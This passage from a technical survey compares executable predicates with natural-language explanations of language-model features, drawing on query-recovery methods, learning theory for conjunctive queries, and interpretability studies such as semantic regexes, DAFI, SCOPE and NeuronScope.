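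*XPOSE* (Pradhan and Haritsa, 2025) extends the method to "or", unions of several queries, and conditions that compare two columns. Suppose the hidden query requires a supplier's balance to be no higher than the price of an order, and the remaining rows have a balance of 2,530.46 and a price of 150,971.81. Bisection finds that the price must be at least 2,530.46, which is also the balance. XPOSE therefore raises the balance to 150,971.81 and bisects again. The lower limit on the price rises to the same number, so the query compares the price with the balance, not with a constant.

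Xpose also gives a language model the partly recovered query and a written description of the program's purpose, because changing the data was not enough to recover nested queries. In a standard benchmark, the two methods together recovered all 13 queries that neither could fully recover alone. The language model got only five of the benchmark's queries right from the descriptions alone. Most of the 13 took several hundred runs of the program, and one took more than ten thousand.

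### The same steps on a text

One proposal is to apply these steps to a feature by starting from a text on which it fires, such as "The lease ends on March **31**.", and deleting tokens for as long as it keeps firing. In a language model that reads from left to right, later tokens can't affect the activation at "31", so the full stop can be deleted without a test. The most specific conjunctive query for the dates required that full stop, so the model's reading order already rules that query out as an explanation.

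Halving works better on tables than on texts, because UNMASQUE needs only one row from each table, while a feature may depend on two tokens that fall in different halves of a text. Deleting one token or a short phrase at a time avoids this problem.

Some features stop firing when the text is too short. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, cut each example to the firing token and ten tokens on either side. They kept a feature only if it still fired on at least 90% of its shortened examples. This rule and another that removed rare features excluded 35% of features on average in smaller autoencoders, and 79% in autoencoders with a million features. The excluded features may depend on more distant context, or the model may behave differently near the start of a text.

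If "March 31" is enough to make the feature fire, the next step is to change one token at a time. If the feature doesn't fire on "Room **31**" or "March **issue**", both the month and the number seem to matter. Bisection can find numeric limits. If the feature fires on "July **1969**" but not on "July **9999**", 13 runs are enough to find a point between them where it stops firing. Bisection finds only one such point, though, and a feature that fires on both days and years would have several.

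Xpose's method for matching columns also has a counterpart for model features. If a feature fires on any word that has already occurred in the text, changing either copy of the word stops it from firing, but changing both to the same new word should make it fire again.

Finding a condition like "not in code" requires adding text, such as the "#" that turns a date into a code comment, because a firing text contains no code to delete. Conditions with "or" need repeated searches, since a shortened text will usually keep only one of the alternatives. The next search starts from a firing text that the first predicate misses. Xpose does something similar when a query accepts several values for a column, shrinking the database once for each value.

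### When a set of examples leaves only one query

ten Cate and Dalmau (2020), in *Conjunctive Queries*, studied which queries a finite set of examples can pin down. A set of positive and negative examples *uniquely characterises* a query if the query fits them and every other fitting query in the language is equivalent to it. One of their motivating cases is close to the problem of explaining a feature. Google shows panels of facts beside some search results, and a mixture of database queries, hand-written code and machine-learned models decides when each panel appears. A simple query that reproduced those decisions would make the panels easier to compare.

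For conjunctions of atoms on a single token, the characterising sets are small. Four tokens are enough for "A and B". The feature has to fire on a date in prose and on a date in code, which rules out any condition on C. It must not fire on "12 eggs" or "March issue", which shows that neither A nor B can be dropped. In general, a conjunction of k conditions needs at most k + 2 examples:

- two positive examples that differ on every atom the conjunction doesn't mention;
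- one negative example for each condition, which breaks that condition and no other.

With 1,000 atoms and three conditions, this takes five examples, whereas the earlier bound for random rows was about 22,000. However, one can choose these five only after guessing the right conjunction, so they confirm a predicate but don't help to find it. It may also be impossible to write a single text that makes all 997 other atoms true, and then several positive examples are needed instead of one.

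Conjunctive queries can also relate one token to others, and the negative examples then need more care. For the query "x is capitalised and inside a quotation", one negative example needs a capitalised x outside any quotation, and another needs a lower-case x inside one. Each must also contain some other word that is both capitalised and quoted, because otherwise the examples would not rule out "x is capitalised, and some word is both capitalised and quoted".

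Only some conjunctive queries have a finite characterising set. Ten Cate and Dalmau build on earlier results to show that a query has one exactly when, after any redundant conditions are removed, every loop passes through x, the item the query returns. The loop in the earlier query for a repeated word passes through x, so that query has a finite characterising set. In "some word before x has occurred twice", the loop connects two earlier tokens and does not pass through x, so no finite set characterises it.

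A simpler query shows why. Suppose the query is "x is a number, and some item links to itself", and the largest example in a finite set has n items. The query "x is a number, and there are n + 1 items, not necessarily different, that all link to each other" gives the same answers on that set. It is true on every positive example, because all n + 1 variables can stand for the item that links to itself. It is false on every negative example, because either x isn't a number or no item links to itself. If no item links to itself, the variables would need n + 1 different items, and no example has that many. The same construction works for any finite set, so adding more examples can't rule out every alternative to the original query.

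When every loop passes through x, ten Cate and Dalmau show that a learner can find the hidden query in polynomial time by choosing examples and observing only whether the query accepts them. For conjunctive queries in general, the learner also needs to be given a counterexample whenever its guess is wrong. For a feature, one could approximate this by searching the corpus for rows where the predicate and the feature disagree.

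Whether a set of examples singles out one candidate also depends on the language the candidates are written in. *On the Power and Limitations of Examples for Description Logic Concepts* (ten Cate, Koudijs and Ozaki, 2024) gives a case where an electric bicycle is a positive example, and an ordinary bicycle and an electric car are negative ones. In a basic description logic, only "a bicycle that contains a battery" fits, but if the logic also has "not", so does "a bicycle that doesn't contain a basket". Once a language combines "not" with conditions on related items, some of its concepts can't be singled out by any finite set of examples. Absence rules that depend on other tokens need this combination.

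### Tests on neurons and features

*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses new inputs to test explanations of neurons in image networks. The method groups the images that activate a neuron most strongly, then matches each group to concepts from a fixed list. An image generator draws new pictures of each concept, and the concept's *activation rate* is the share of these pictures that push the neuron into the top 1% of its usual range. For one neuron, the strongest images produced both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat" as concepts. Their activation rates were 0.26 and 0.98, which is clear evidence for preferring "curly dense coat".

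In one network, the concepts that passed the test had a mean activation rate of 86%, compared with 58% for the best earlier method. This comparison overstates the improvement because Ji and colleagues discard the concepts with below-average rates and recalculate the mean for the rest, which automatically raises it. Without this verification step, their method reached 73%. A fairer test would draw a second set of pictures for the surviving concepts and apply the same filter to the other methods.

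The activation rate also measures only precision, so a description that is too narrow can get a perfect score. *From Input to Output* tests for overly narrow descriptions too. Its agent, DAFI, describes language-model features. It has a language model write some prompts that fit the description and should activate the feature, and others that fall just outside it and should not. The score combines the two success rates. On 100 features, DAFI's descriptions scored 91% and *SAGE*'s scored 78%. DAFI probably has some advantage because it uses this same score to revise its descriptions.

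DAFI can also work without a corpus. It puts every token in the model's vocabulary into a short template, such as "The" followed by the token, and records which ones activate the feature. Its final score was 89% when it started from a single such template and 91% when it started from corpus examples. However, the "The" template would miss a feature that fires on numbers only after a month name. Finding that feature would take a template such as "March" followed by the token.

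The agent in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* writes 24 test texts by default, divided into positive, negative, edge and adversarial cases, and aims for 80% accuracy. If the four groups are the same size, a description can fail four of the six adversarial cases and still pass, so it is worth checking each group's accuracy separately.

### How new inputs can mislead

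*Unnatural inputs.* A hidden query applies the same rule to any database, so UNMASQUE can make customer numbers negative without affecting how the query works. A network also gives answers for strange inputs, but its behaviour on them may be a poor guide to its behaviour on ordinary text. Artificial inputs can also differ from real ones in ways that nobody intended. Ji and colleagues found a mean activation rate of 75% for a network for satellite images and 84% for one trained on ordinary scenes. They attribute the lower rate to generated pictures that look unlike real aerial views.

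Some tests are impossible because the atoms contradict each other. Ten Cate and colleagues give the example of "red cat" and "red cat that isn't a dog". Only a red animal that is both a cat and a dog could separate them. If the researcher adds the fact that no cat is a dog, the two descriptions become equivalent and no test is needed. For text, a list of facts like "no number is a month name" would keep a search from looking for impossible tokens.

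Editing an input can change several atoms at once. Replacing "31" with "issue" changes whether the token is a number, but also its part of speech, its length and the meaning of the phrase. Moving a date into a code comment changes most of the words around it. It is safer to recompute every atom for the new text and add it to the table as a new row than to assume that only the intended atom changed. It also helps to use several replacements that have little in common except the number, such as "Room 31", "Gate 31" and "Chapter 31".

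Image editing offers finer control because the agent in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) can change the colour of a suit and leave the rest of the picture alone. In one case, its experiments showed that a vision model gave its highest scores to images showing direct interaction with children, not to images of educational settings in general.

*A condition outside the language.* The yes/yes result in the two-test example shows that no conjunction fits, but it is often less obvious that the language can't express the true condition. One benchmark query in Pradhan and Haritsa finds suppliers whose stock of a part is more than half the amount they shipped in a year. The part of Xpose that changes the data can't express this condition, so it returned two constant limits, a stock of at least 12 and a shipment of at most 9,687.99. A row with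 4,844 parts in stock and 22 shipped would produce exactly these limits. They describe the one row left after shrinking, and the language model had to use the written description to correct them.

A feature could mislead a researcher in the same way. Suppose it fires on any number larger than the one before it. Bisecting the second number in "from 12 to **31**" would give a lower limit of 13, while doing so in "from 40 to **95**" would give 41. Either limit looks like a constant on its own, so it is worth repeating the procedure with several different texts.

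The vocabulary may also lack a distinction that the feature depends on. Tian and colleagues gave a language model 15 examples that activate a feature and had it write ten similar texts. Of 1,347 features that scored well on a standard interpretability test, 82 activated on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. Human raters judged that 79% of the texts that failed to activate their feature were indistinguishable from the original examples, compared with 83% of real examples, so bad writing by the language model can't explain most of the failures.

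Tian and colleagues describe one cause of such failures. A feature for mathematics may stay off on algebra texts because training favours firing only the more specific algebra feature. The predicate "is about mathematics" would then fail on every algebra text, and correcting it would require an atom for algebra and a "not".

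## Executable predicates compared with natural-language explanations

"Is about mathematics" is easy to write as a description, but there is no exact test for it, so a predicate can use it only if a person or another model labels the texts. A predicate can check for "a number after a month name" without such labels. Whether a predicate or a natural-language explanation is better therefore depends on the feature, and on who will read the explanation and why. Database researchers rarely face this choice because the queries they try to recover were written in SQL. The evidence comparing the two forms comes almost entirely from work on neural networks, along with one system for checking text against written policies.

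### What each form gives

Suppose two researchers describe the feature in the running example. One writes the sentence "numbers that are part of a date", and the other writes the predicate "A and B" (a number after a month name). The two sound alike, but they disagree on some texts:

| Text | "Numbers that are part of a date" | "A and B" |
|---|---|---|
| The lease ends on March **31**. | yes | yes |
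| The lease ends on 31/**03**. | yes | no |
| In March **12** people left. | no | yes |
| They met in the summer of **1969**. | depends on the reader | no |

A computer can run an executable predicate on a million tokens and list every error. It can also count the rows on which two predicates differ, or count their atoms to see which is shorter. If a predicate excludes "03" and the feature fires on it, the predicate is wrong about that row under any interpretation. But someone defending a natural-language explanation that mentions dates could decide after seeing the activation whether "the summer of 1969" counts as a date.

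An executable predicate can be exact and still state the wrong condition. For example, a predicate that selects any number after a month name would select "12" in "In March 12 people left", which its author probably didn't intend.

Unlike an executable predicate, a sentence can name something for which no test exists, such as sarcasm or an insincere apology, or something that the vocabulary of atoms lacks, like the vertical rails in Mu and Andreas's pictures. Anyone who reads English can also use a sentence immediately. But as Hayes and colleagues point out, nobody can insert a sentence into a network in place of one of its parts.

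Work on Bongard problems, puzzles in which the solver must find a rule that separates two groups of pictures, suggests that executable predicates and natural-language explanations complement each other. *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning* (2026) reports that natural-language reasoning did better on puzzles that needed high-level concepts, while programs did better on those that needed exact calculation. These were visual puzzles with known answers, so the result is only suggestive evidence about model features.

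### Strict tests of natural-language explanations

In 2023, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested descriptions that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. The researchers drew 300 neurons at random from about 1,700 whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that each description covered and wrote a sentence containing each one. The researchers also collected passages on which each neuron fired and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the neuron's description covered them.

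On average, the neurons fired in 64% of the cases that their descriptions covered, and the descriptions covered 50% of the cases in which the neurons fired. The mean F1 was 0.56. One neuron described as "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia. Higher scores from GPT-4 did not correspond to higher F1 (correlation −0.1), though all 300 scores were in a narrow range.

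The researchers left ambiguous sentences out of the tests, so vague wording doesn't explain these errors. GPT-3.5 was also unreliable on descriptions of spelling, so for those they checked the words with regular expressions, in effect translating the sentences that had an exact meaning into predicates.

They then tested whether the neurons affected the model's output. GPT-2 XL continues "The year after 2000 is" with 2001. If a group of neurons encodes the year, copying their values from this text into "The year after 2023 is" should change the answer from 2024 to 2001. On most tasks, choosing neurons by their GPT-4 descriptions worked about as well as choosing them at random. Choosing neurons that were active on relevant words and inactive on others worked far better. This method is much like scoring each neuron against a word-list predicate, although it had the advantage of using the test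 inputs.

These error rates are now mainly of historical interest, because they concern single neurons, which are often polysemantic, and descriptions that GPT-4 wrote from a few examples of each neuron. More recent descriptions, such as DAFI's, score higher on two-sided tests, but better models don't prevent ambiguous wording. "Sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" leaves it unclear whether the neuron should fire on a question mark. More than 30% of GPT-4's descriptions contained the words "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which could mean toppings or all Italian food. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* considers using a restricted form of English to reduce ambiguity, but people would need training to read it, and the paper suggests that an existing programming language may then be the better choice.

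A sentence can also be accurate and still fail to identify a feature. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) examines labels that experts had written for 722 autoencoder features in two language models. The experts used only 235 different labels, and 82% of the features shared a label with at least one other feature. "Plural nouns" alone covered 101 features. Identifying one of 722 features takes log₂ 722, or about 9.5 bits of information, but the labels supply 6.65 bits on average. The remaining 2.85 bits correspond to a choice between about seven features.

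The most common labels nearly all concern singular and plural forms, so this collection is probably unusually repetitive. The experts also knew that the labels were incomplete. For example, they recorded in separate notes that some of the "plural nouns" features fired in algebra or in scientific text. A list of labels alone omits these distinctions.

Standard scores don't reveal the problem, because "plural nouns" can predict each of the 101 features fairly well. McCann proposes a test that uses pairs of similar features. A judge reads the description of one feature and compares two texts, one on which only that feature fires and one on which only the other does. If the description distinguishes the features, the judge should pick the text on which the described feature fires. For two features that are both described as "plural nouns", the judge would do no better than chance.

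A computer can run a predicate on the rows where exactly one of the two features fires, so this test doesn't require a judge. A predicate also can't exactly fit two features that fire on different rows of the same table. But if no predicate fits exactly, "is a plural noun" could still be the best short predicate for many features.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* that features that seem to represent reasoning may partly reflect superficial cues that tend to accompany it. They test such features by injecting tokens into other text and by having a language model look for counterexamples. A predicate can serve as a rival explanation to the label. For example, if a predicate that checks for words such as "therefore" and "wait" predicts a feature as well as the label "reasoning" does, there is little reason to prefer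 the label.

### Semantic regexes

No one appears to have compared fully executable predicates with sentences on a large set of autoencoder features. The closest comparison is with semantic regexes, the structured descriptions that Boggust and colleagues developed. They look like regular expressions but can also refer to meanings:

| Component | Example | What it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol | `[:symbol color:]` | The exact string "color" |
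| Lexeme | `[:lexeme color:]` | Forms of the word, such as "colors" and "coloring" |
| Field | `[:field color:]` | Members of the category, such as "red" and "blue" |
| Context | `@{:context politics:}([:field color:])` | "Blue" in "a blue state" but not in "blue skies" |
| Sequence | `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]` | A time followed by "p.m." |

A vertical bar between two parts means "or", and a question mark makes a part optional. The pattern `[:field month:][:field number:]` could describe the feature in the running example. It covers the whole phrase, so it doesn't specify whether the feature fires on the month, the number or both.

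Boggust and colleagues tested 100 features per layer from each of three sets of autoencoder features, one from GPT-2 and two from Gemma-2-2B. GPT-4o-mini wrote a semantic regex for each feature, along with sentences produced by two existing methods. One of these, token-act-pair, lists the activation of every token in five examples. The other, max-acts, marks the firing tokens in 20 examples. GPT-4o-mini then scored all the descriptions. Averaged over the three sets, the results were:

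| Score | token-act-pair | max-acts | Semantic regex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity: do texts written from the description activate the feature? | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Detection: does the judge recognise activating texts? | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Fuzzing: does the judge recognise activating tokens? | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Responsiveness: like detection, but with a Gini index | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
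| Purity: like detection, but with average precision | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Faithfulness: does the description match the text produced when the feature is turned up? | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.34 |

Semantic regexes matched natural language on clarity, but max-acts did better on the other five scores, so the results only partly support Boggust and colleagues' conclusion that semantic regexes are as accurate as natural language. Their statistical test counts semantic regexes as no worse than natural language if they are at most 5% worse. They report that semantic regexes met this standard on clarity in all three sets, but on detection and responsiveness in only one set each. When a larger model, GPT-4o, both wrote and judged the explanations, semantic regexes still had lower purity on a sample of GPT-2 features, at 0.74 against 0.84 and 0.86 for the two kinds of natural-language explanation.

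Factors other than the format may explain part of the difference. The prompt for semantic regexes contained ten examples of each feature, half as many as max-acts used. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, also had to learn the notation from a short explanation and sometimes misread it, which may account for some of the lost accuracy.

Semantic regexes were shorter and more consistent. Their median length was 41 characters, against 139 for max-acts and 55 for token-act-pair. To measure consistency, Boggust and colleagues generated five descriptions of the same feature from different random examples. The semantic regexes were identical 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% for token-act-pair and 0% for max-acts.

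Counting identical strings understates the consistency of long sentences, which can differ in wording but mean the same thing. It also favors languages with few possible descriptions. A language with only one description would be perfectly consistent, but it would describe every feature the same way, which is the extreme form of McCann's problem. Identical wording matters less for executable predicates, because a computer can check whether two versions pick the same rows.

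The structure also lets researchers count a description's components. In a larger sample of 1,000 features per layer, semantic regexes for later layers had more components and relied more on categories than on forms of a word. This suggests that later features respond to more complex conditions, a trend that would be hard to measure from sentences. However, GPT-4o-mini may also write longer patterns when it can't find a good one, so length is an imperfect measure of complexity.

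### What people understood

Boggust and colleagues also ran a study with 24 AI experts from their organisation. They chose 12 features for which both the semantic regex and the max-acts sentence were accurate. Each participant read three descriptions of each kind, each for a different feature. For each description, they wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one near miss that should not. The score was the highest activation among the three phrases minus the activation of the near miss, so participants scored higher if they understood where the feature stops firing.

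Participants did at least as well with semantic regexes as with natural-language explanations on 9 of the 12 features. For a feature that fired on times followed by "p.m.", everyone who saw the regex included "p.m." in their phrases. One person who saw the natural-language explanation, which mentioned hours "in the 'p.m.' format", took it to mean any time in the evening. For a feature that fired on the words "expected to", the natural-language explanation added that the phrase indicates anticipation. This led one reader to assume that text discussing the phrase itself wouldn't activate the feature, but such text activated it strongly.

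On two features, the natural-language explanations did much better than the predicates. One of these features fired strongly on days of the week within full sentences. Many people who saw `[:field days of the week:]` wrote only "Monday", which activated the feature slightly, while the explanation "days of the week indicating specific events" led people to write longer phrases.

The study was small, with an average of six people seeing each feature in each format. Even if the formats were equally good, semantic regexes would come out ahead on at least nine of 12 features about 7% of the time, and the nine here may include ties. The study does show that experts can use a simple formal notation after reading one example and a short explanation, which weakens the objection that formal descriptions require special training. But every description in the study was accurate, so the results don't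 show how people cope with features that are hard to describe.

### Structured but not deterministic

A language model decides what matches a semantic regex, even though the notation looks executable. One feature that fired on famous musicians such as Taylor Swift was described as `[:field musician:]`. The notation doesn't specify whether the word "guitarist" belongs to that field, or whether `[:symbol fruit:]` matches "Fruit" with a capital letter. A different model, or the same model on another run, could give a different answer for the same text.

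Parts of the language could become fully executable. A string comparison can check a symbol once someone decides whether capitalization matters. A standard language-processing library can find the forms of a word, and a fixed list can replace a small field such as the months. Broad fields and contexts are harder because they depend on meaning. This conversion is only a proposal, but it would show which parts of a description still depend on a judge.

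The notation fails for heavily polysemantic features. It can express a simple mixture, such as a feature for clothing and the name Ernest, by joining two fields with "or". For more complex mixtures, GPT-4o-mini produced long lists of unrelated symbols, including "by", "last", "then" and an opening bracket, and a reader can't tell from such a list what to expect next.

### Code that puts questions to a model

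*SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) combines code and natural language differently, by turning a written policy into a Python program. Ordinary functions handle anything exact, such as counting words or extracting part of a text. For anything that needs judgement, the program sends a small language model a narrow question, usually one with a yes-or-no answer. The Python code determines which questions to ask about which parts of the text, and combines the answers.

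One test task comes from a fitness app in which an automated critic checks short coaching messages. The program has to decide whether the critic was right. It asks the model five questions about the message and counts the words and sentences itself. Two more questions check whether the critic's evidence supports its complaints. The program then returns "pass", "fail" or "bug". If the result is wrong, a person can look at the individual answers to find where the error occurred.

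To build such a program, SCOPE starts with the whole policy as a single question. A strong language model examines the errors and rewrites or splits questions. Other models write new texts on which the program and the policy are likely to disagree, targeting either a single question or the whole program. The strong model labels each text, and SCOPE adds the text to the training data if the strong model's label matches the intended one. Without these extra texts, accuracy was lower on three of the four tasks, for example 78% instead of 84% on the coaching task.

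With the weakest model answering the questions, SCOPE's accuracy on the four tasks was 78–87%, compared with 38–60% when the same model received the policy directly. SCOPE's answers were also fairly stable. When Mazza and Levi ran two inexpensive models five times on one task, 5–7% of the results changed at least once, compared with 26% and 37% for two leading reasoning models that received the whole task at once. However, the inexpensive models also ran with their reasoning turned off, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of SCOPE.

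Mazza and Levi built SCOPE for policies and did not test it on features. A program in this style for a feature that fires on dates in legal documents might look like this:

```
def fires(tokens, i):
    return (i > 0 and tokens[i].isdigit()
            and tokens[i - 1] in MONTHS
            and ask("Is this a legal document?", tokens[:i + 1]))
```

Here `ask` sends a question to a small model. Python stops evaluating an "and" as soon as one part is false, so it calls the model only for dates. Suppose a million tokens include 10,000 dates, of which 1,000 are in legal documents, and the model answers 1% of questions wrongly. The program then makes 10,000 calls and produces about 90 false alarms, for a precision of about 92%. If the model instead checked every token against the whole condition, with the same error rate, it would produce about 10,000 false alarms, for a precision of about 9%.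 Putting the exact conditions first therefore reduces both model calls and false alarms.

Features also have an advantage over policies, because running the network under study gives a feature's correct activation on new texts. SCOPE relies on a strong model's reading of the policy to label new texts, and that reading can be wrong. For a feature, the search could start from a natural-language description instead of a policy and gradually replace the description's vague parts with code or narrower questions.

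### Several descriptions for one neuron

Researchers who prefer natural language also have ways to deal with descriptions that are too broad. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* tests explanations on texts that resemble the activating examples, and finds that breaking an explanation into components improves it. In one prompt, *SAEVerbalizer* instructs a judge to be conservative about vague explanations such as "things", "terms" or "important words".

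*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gives each polysemantic neuron several descriptions. GPT-4o first writes broad explanations from the examples that activate the neuron most strongly, then splits them into single conditions. A clustering program groups conditions with similar meanings and picks one from each group. GPT-4o then rewrites each chosen condition up to five times, using a score for how well the description predicts the neuron's activations on other text.

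For neurons that fired especially often, NeuronScope gave about five descriptions per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B and between two and three in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Rewriting the descriptions raised their average correlation with the true activations by 0.05 to 0.10, to between 0.39 and 0.66 depending on the layer and model. Some increase is unsurprising, because the rewriting step selects descriptions by this kind of score. The numerical comparison is with NeuronScope's own descriptions before rewriting, so it doesn't measure how much the method gains by using several descriptions instead of one. Liu and colleagues compare it with an outside method only through examples.

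One of those examples shows a weakness of separate sentences. A neuron in Llama has three descriptions:

- the token "Rolla", the name of a town in Missouri;
- towns with notable institutions, events or characteristics;
- any town or city in the world, whatever the context.

If any one of these descriptions is enough to make the neuron fire, the third makes the other two unnecessary, because Rolla is a town. The list may reflect differences in strength, since the description for "Rolla" mentions the strongest activation, or the third description may be too broad. Running the model on "Marrakesh" would be a good first test. If the descriptions were predicates, a program could detect the overlap by checking whether one predicate picks every row that another does.

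Predicates joined by "or" are the formal counterpart of a list of descriptions. In both, each alternative should cover rows that the others miss. NeuronScope's clustering removes descriptions with similar wording, but the remaining ones may still describe the same behaviour.

### Choosing a form

Executable predicates and natural-language explanations need the same kind of evidence. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) treat a feature description as a hypothesis. They count selected activating examples alone as weak evidence for a description, and correct predictions on unseen positive and negative examples as moderate evidence. For stronger evidence, the description has to survive near misses and counterexamples and distinguish the feature from similar ones. A high score doesn't show that training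 produced a meaningful feature, since *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that random baselines were competitive with trained autoencoders on four standard measures.

The following choices seem reasonable given the evidence so far, though no study has tested them as a set:

| Situation | Form to prefer |
|---|---|
| The feature depends on spelling, particular words, position or grammar | Code |
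| An exact condition applies only in a certain kind of text | Code with a question to a model |
| Someone wants to sort or compare thousands of features | Structured descriptions |
| The feature tracks a concept for which there is no test | Sentences, with near misses to show their limits |
| The feature fires on several unrelated kinds of input | A separate predicate or sentence for each kind |
| Other people will rely on the explanation, for example in a monitoring tool | A predicate with a short explanation in prose |

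If it isn't clear which row applies, a researcher can score a quick-to-build predicate and a one-sentence explanation on the same new texts. A language model has to apply the sentence, so the comparison works best on a sample with many near misses. If the sentence does much better, the predicate vocabulary probably lacks an important atom. If the two do equally well, the predicate is usually the better choice, because anyone can rerun it without depending on a particular judge.

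The choice also depends on the reader. Someone browsing features for the first time will learn more from "dates in prose" than from a function, and can tolerate some errors. An engineer who wants an alarm whenever a feature should have fired needs a condition that gives the same answer every time. A predicate with a plain-English sentence beside it can serve both readers, as long as the predicate takes precedence wherever the sentence disagrees with it.

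A natural-language explanation should cover no more than the predicate does. For "A and B", a fair version would be "numbers directly after a month name, as in 'March 31'; not tested on numeric dates such as 31/03". "Dates" would be too broad because it includes numeric dates, which the predicate rejects and nobody has run through the model.
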